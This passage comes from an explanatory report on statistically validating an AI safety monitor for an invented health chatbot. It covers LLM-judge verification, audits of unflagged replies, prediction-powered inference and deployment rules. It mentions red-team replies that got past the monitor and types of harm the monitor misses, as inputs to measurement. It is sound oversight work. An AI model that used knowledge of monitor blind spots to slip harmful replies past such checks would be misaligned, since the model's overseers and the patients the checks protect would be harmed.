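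This seems too low for the liar he describes. A judge that has prepared for one of the two challenges should pass whenever the verifier picks that one, which happens half the time. Its chance of passing three rounds is therefore at least (1/2)³, or 12.5%. If it also passes the other challenge half the time by guessing, its chance is 3/4 per round and 42% over all three. An operator could compensate by adding rounds, but would need about ten to bring the chance of passing all r rounds, (3/4)ʳ, below 6%.

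More rounds don't help against a judge that is consistently mistaken. Suppose the judge and the verifier both wrongly use 15,000 mg a day as the painkiller's limit. Both will find that neither reply recommends too much, so the judge passes the dose criterion every time. The proof assumes that a judge without the relevant knowledge guesses and eventually fails, but a judge with a fixed misunderstanding gives the same wrong answer in every round. The risk is greatest when the judge and the verifier are the same model.

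An experiment by de Wynter shows that a judge can pass every challenge and still often be wrong. He tested a decision tree, a simple classifier, on strings of zeros and ones. Its success rate was 100%, but only 62.2% of its labels were correct. He attributes this to the part that generated the new strings, which could satisfy the verifier every time. When he gave the tree strings with a different labelling rule, its success rate fell to 4.8%, so the test detected that the tree didn't know the new rule.

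A second experiment is closer to an operator's situation. De Wynter collected 1,015 pairs of prompts and GPT-4o answers, professionally translated into West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. Four native speakers labelled them so that he could check the results. GPT-4.1 was both judge and verifier, with different instructions for each role. It decided whether each answer met six criteria, such as being correct and being in West Frisian.

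With the right rubric, the judge's success rate was 86% to 88% and its accuracy was 76.3%. With a deliberately wrong rubric, which required answers in Dutch, for example, the success rate was just over 1% and the accuracy was 51.5%. A small model with poor West Frisian had a success rate of about 35% with the right rubric. The success rate therefore separated a fairly good judge from a poor one, but it was about ten points higher than the good judge's accuracy with the right rubric.

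The experiment was also easier than a real validation in two ways. Its faulty rubric asked for the wrong language, which is a much cruder fault than overlooking one type of harm. De Wynter had used labelled examples to choose the instructions that worked best with the right rubric, which an operator without labels can't do.

He says that the result depends on the rubric and that a high success rate doesn't make a judge infallible. A judge can satisfy the verifier on every criterion and still miss a type of harm the rubric leaves out, just as a monitor can pass every test based on an incomplete policy.

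## Adding a small sample of human judgements and reporting the result

Tests on rewritten and invented replies don't measure how much harm the monitor misses in live traffic. If the contract lets people read real replies, a few hundred human judgements can reduce this uncertainty, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on which replies they read.

### Why a random sample disappoints

In the invented health service, the monitor leaves 197,842 replies unflagged each month, and 40 of them are harmful. If a clinician reads 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged replies, the chance of finding nothing harmful is (1 − 40/197,842)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. Even then, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful replies would be 0.3%, so there could be about 590 missed replies a month. If staff have also reviewed every flagged reply and confirmed that 160 are harmful, the authority can claim only that recall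 is above 160/(160 + 590), or about 21%.

Lawyers have the same problem when they search large document collections for evidence. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample of the documents a search didn't return may contain nothing relevant, falsely suggesting perfect recall. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate the share of unreturned documents that are relevant to within two percentage points. For the health authority, two percentage points would be nearly 4,000 replies, about 100 times the true number of misses.

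Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that nobody can avoid this labelling effort without making assumptions. Labels on flagged items alone give no useful upper limit on misses, because every unflagged item could be harmful without changing those labels. To show that fewer than m of N₀ unflagged items are harmful, any valid method requires labels for on the order of N₀/m of them, even if none are harmful and the method uses earlier labels to choose each item.

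A plain random sample comes close to this limit. If it contains no misses, about 3N₀/m readings are enough for 95% confidence. To show that recall is above 50%, the authority must rule out 160 misses, which takes about 3,700 readings with no misses found. If there are actually 40 misses, the chance that a sample of this size contains none of them is only about 47%.

### Weighted audits

The flagged replies are the easiest place to start. If staff can't review them all, they can review a random sample. For example, if 22 of 300 sampled replies were harmful, the 95% confidence interval for precision would be 4.9% to 10.9%.

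For the unflagged replies, the authority can use other detectors to decide where to look. Suppose 2,000 of them are doubtful because a second detector flagged them, they scored just below the threshold, or they resemble replies that the red team got past the monitor. Suppose also that 30 of the 40 misses are in this group. The clinician divides the same 1,000 readings between the two groups:

| Invented example | Replies | Read | Misses found | Each find counts as | Estimated misses |
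| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubtful | 2,000 | 400 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| All others | 195,842 | 600 | 0 | 326 | 0 |

Each miss the clinician finds counts as 1/p misses, where p is the probability that the clinician would read that reply. Without this weighting, finding six misses in 1,000 readings would give an estimate of 1,187 misses overall.

The estimated recall is 160/190, or 84%, slightly above the true 80% because the clinician found none of the ten misses in the larger group. This would happen in 97% of such audits. In most of the other 3%, the clinician would find one miss, which would add 326 to the estimated number of misses and reduce the estimated recall to 31%. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but it can be far off in any one audit.

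The guarantee is weaker than before because the clinician read fewer replies from the larger group. Exact limits, with a 2.5% chance of error for each group, allow up to 65 misses among the doubtful replies and 1,200 among the others, so recall could be as low as 11%. But this way of sampling gave the authority six real misses to learn from and good evidence that recall is below about 94%.

The random part is still worth keeping because it is the only protection against harm that every detector misses. It also becomes more useful as audit results accumulate. Suppose the authority repeats the audit monthly for a year, nothing important changes, and the clinician finds 72 misses in 4,800 doubtful replies and none in 7,200 others. The lower limit on recall then rises to about 54%.

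Pinterest runs a weighted audit every day to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item the sampling weight

w = Cᵛ · (sᵞ + ε),

where C is the number of views and s is a risk score from another model. The exponents v and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the choice, and the small constant ε gives even low-scoring items some chance of selection. For chatbot replies with one reader each, the first factor drops out.

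In three policy areas, sampling with the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. But relying on the score too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising γ, which sets how heavily sampling relies on the score, from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few sampled violations with very large weights dominated the estimate.

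The clinician's errors also carry large weights. If the clinician wrongly calls one in 1,000 harmless replies harmful, the 600 random readings will contain an average of 0.6 false finds, compared with 0.03 real ones, and each will count as 326 misses. A second person should therefore check every find. Dobi and colleagues face the same problem because a language model labels their samples. They calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about half of the measured violations will be false.

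### Correcting many machine verdicts with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses machine verdicts on all the replies and corrects them with human judgements of a few. *PERRY* (2025) gives the formula for an average:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) · Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)).

The first term is the average machine verdict f over N replies. The second is the average difference between the human judgement Y and the machine verdict over a random sample of n replies.

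Suppose the health authority wants to know how often replies about symptoms omit the required advice on when to see a doctor. A judge flags the omission in 30% of 20,000 replies. A clinician reads 400 of the 20,000 and finds the omission in 100. The judge flagged 120 of the same 400, with 28 false alarms and 8 misses. The average correction is (8 − 28)/400 = −5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 25%.

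The clinician's readings alone would also give 25%, but with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Adding the judge's verdicts reduces the margin to 3.0 points. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 820 human readings.

The method doesn't require an accurate judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions reduce precision but don't invalidate the interval, as long as nobody used the human labels to produce them. If the operator tunes a judge on the same labels, the interval can be far too narrow. In one simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), where 10% of 500 cases had labels, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time.

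Replies from the same conversation also tend to share errors, so they should not be treated as independent. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows the effect of doing so with frames from the same broadcast. Confidence intervals calculated as if the frames were independent contained the true value in 25% to 54% of trials, compared with 93% to 95% in all but one setting when the calculation allowed for the grouping. The authority should therefore sample whole conversations or allow for the grouping in its calculation.

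### What changes when harm is rare

The same formula can give a less precise estimate if the authority uses it to estimate the base rate of harmful replies. Its monitor is wrong about 1.0% of all replies, ten times the share that is harmful, so the corrections vary more than the human labels do. If the true base rate is 0.1% and people read 1,000 random replies, the standard error would be 0.32 percentage points with the monitor's verdicts and 0.10 without them.

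*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the machine verdicts by a weight λ in both terms. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original formula. The method chooses λ from the data, and the result is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. For the invented monitor, the best λ is about 0.07, which improves the estimate only as much as 6% more readings would.

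The authority also can't use the monitor's verdicts to help count the harmful replies that the monitor missed, because every unflagged reply has the same verdict, "harmless". For that, it needs the monitor's scores or another detector.

Some newer methods combine the correction with weighted sampling, asking people to label mainly the cases a model is uncertain about. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the transactions labelled, the methods' nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate in 63% to 82% of trials. The intervals from uniform random sampling and from prediction-powered inference without weighted sampling both did so in 92% of trials.

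Wu and colleagues suspect that confident mistakes contributed to the failure. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the methods rarely selected them, even though each method spread half of its selection probability evenly across all cases. Estimates from a sample without these frauds understate both the fraud rate and the uncertainty. For the health authority, the equivalent would be a polite reply that discourages someone from seeing a doctor but that every detector rates as safe.

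### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Human labels can also help to set the monitor's threshold. The rule by Schirmer and colleagues that limits false alarms has a counterpart for misses. Their monitor raises an alarm when the estimated probability of safety drops below λ. They choose the smallest λ for which

n₀/(n₀ + 1) · M(λ) + 1/(n₀ + 1) ≤ ε,

where M(λ) is the miss rate on n₀ harmful examples and ε is the miss rate that the operator will tolerate.

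For ε = 5%, the rule needs at least 19 harmful examples with no misses. The authority would have to read about 19,000 random replies to find that many. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples, so the threshold from one set may still miss more than 5%. Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter version that limits this risk. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, this version needs at least 59 harmful examples with no misses.

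As with the rule for false alarms, the examples must resemble the live traffic. The 160 harmful replies that staff confirmed among the flags don't qualify because the monitor flagged all of them, so its miss rate on them is zero at the current threshold, regardless of how many other harmful replies it misses.

Seeded cases are easier to get, but then the guarantee covers only harm that resembles the seeds. The invented monitor missed 30 of 300, which gives (30 + 1)/301 = 10.3% in the formula. To limit misses to 10%, the authority would have to make the monitor slightly stricter, so that it missed at most 29. The authority should then count the extra false alarms on random live replies.

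### Recording disagreement

Expert readers will disagree about some replies. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged whether replies about mental health and related topics were desirable agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Reducing their judgements to one label per reply can lead an operator to choose the wrong LLM judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that existing validation methods can select judges that perform up to 34% worse than those selected by methods that allow for disagreement.

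The health authority could have each reader independently choose "harmful", "harmless" or "the policy doesn't decide", and name the relevant rule and passage. It should keep these original verdicts even if the readers agree after discussing them. The discussion may show that one reader overlooked a dose, or that they interpret a rule differently, in which case the policy needs revising.

The authority can then report a range. Suppose both readers call 160 of the flagged replies harmful and disagree about 20 more. Among the 400 doubtful replies, both call 6 harmful and disagree about 4. If disputed replies count as harmless, estimated recall is 160/190, or 84%. If they count as harmful, it is 180/230, or 78%. This range reflects only the readers' disagreement and doesn't include sampling error.

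### A one-page report

The report should first identify what the authority tested, much as a Judge Card does for a judge. It should then give each result along with the claims that result does and doesn't support, as in a claim contract. For the invented service, the report might read as follows.

*Monitor version 3, threshold 50, policy version 2, chatbot version 5. New-language service, one month of traffic, 200,000 replies. Two clinicians read the audited replies independently.*

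| Test | Result | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrases | 42 valid flips in 1,000 pairs, after removing 20 invalid ones | At least 2.1% of the verdicts in this test were wrong | The other verdicts were right |
| Severity ladders | 24 reversals in 1,200 pairs at least two rungs apart | The monitor usually ranks overdoses correctly | The threshold is right |
| Seeded cases | 270 of 300 caught, but only 37 of 60 that discourage seeing a doctor | The monitor is weak on one known type of harm | Recall on live traffic is 90% |
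| Known contrast | Safety score fell 15 points without the stroke instruction; clinicians confirmed worse advice | The scoring apparatus responds to this fault | It responds to other faults |
| Red team | 52 confirmed misses, 10 disputed | People can get harmful replies past the monitor | Such replies are common, or there are no other weaknesses |
| Other detectors | Recall estimate of 80%; 66% to 97% if one pair shares 40 extra false alarms | Recall is about 80% if errors are nearly independent | The errors are nearly independent |
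| Review of all flags | 160 of 2,158 harmful | Precision was 7.4% this month | The monitor catches most harm |
| Audit of unflagged replies | 6 misses in 400 doubtful replies, 0 in 600 others | The monitor misses some live harm; recall is probably between 11% and 94% | Recall is 84% |

The page should include the range in the last row, even though it is very wide, because readers might otherwise take the 90% from the seeded cases as the result. It should also list the policy rules that no test covered.

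### Deciding whether to deploy

The authority should write its decision rules before it sees the results. The decision is mainly about the chatbot, since running it with a mediocre monitor is usually safer than running it with none. One possible set of rules is:

| Decision | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Deploy | The lower limit on live recall meets the requirement, recall on every serious type of seeded harm is at least 80%, and no ordinary question leads to a known serious miss |
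| Deploy with human review | Live recall is uncertain or some types of harm fail, but people can check the replies at risk before users see them |
| Hold back | A serious type of harm fails and nobody can check those replies in time, or the tests themselves are unsound |

The 80% figure depends on how badly a miss could injure someone and on what residents would do without the chatbot, so no statistical method can supply it.

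The invented monitor caught 62% of the seeded replies that discourage people from seeing a doctor, with a 95% interval of 49% to 73%, so it doesn't qualify for the first option. Having staff review the 72 or so replies it flags each day wouldn't solve the problem, because they wouldn't see the dangerous replies it misses. The authority could have nurses answer all questions about whether to seek care and let the chatbot handle the rest, with staff checking flagged replies before release. If no nurses are available, it should hold the service back.

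### When to run the tests again

A validation applies to one combination of monitor, chatbot, policy and traffic. The authority doesn't have to repeat everything after each change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| Monitor's model, instructions or threshold | All stored tests of the monitor, then an audit with fresh labels |
| Chatbot's model or instructions | Paraphrases, seeded cases and known contrasts with its new replies, then an audit |
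| Policy | Tests of the changed rules, new labels where those rules apply, and rewordings of the policy |
| New language, user group or subject | Seeded cases and red-teaming for the new traffic, then an audit |

The labels must be fresh because, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out, labels that helped to redesign a filter can't also certify it.

The authority can check for unannounced updates by a supplier by running a stored set of texts every week and seeing whether more verdicts change than jitter would explain. At Pinterest, when the measured rate of violations moves unexpectedly, Dobi and colleagues relabel the same items and send those with the most influence on the result to experts. This helps them tell whether the labelling model or the content has changed.

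The number of flags is a weaker warning. If the invented monitor's recall fell from 80% to 60%, it would miss twice as many harmful replies, but its monthly flags would drop only from 2,158 to 2,118. That drop of 40 is smaller than the change of about 46 that chance alone typically causes, so the authority has to continue the monthly audit even when the flag count is steady.
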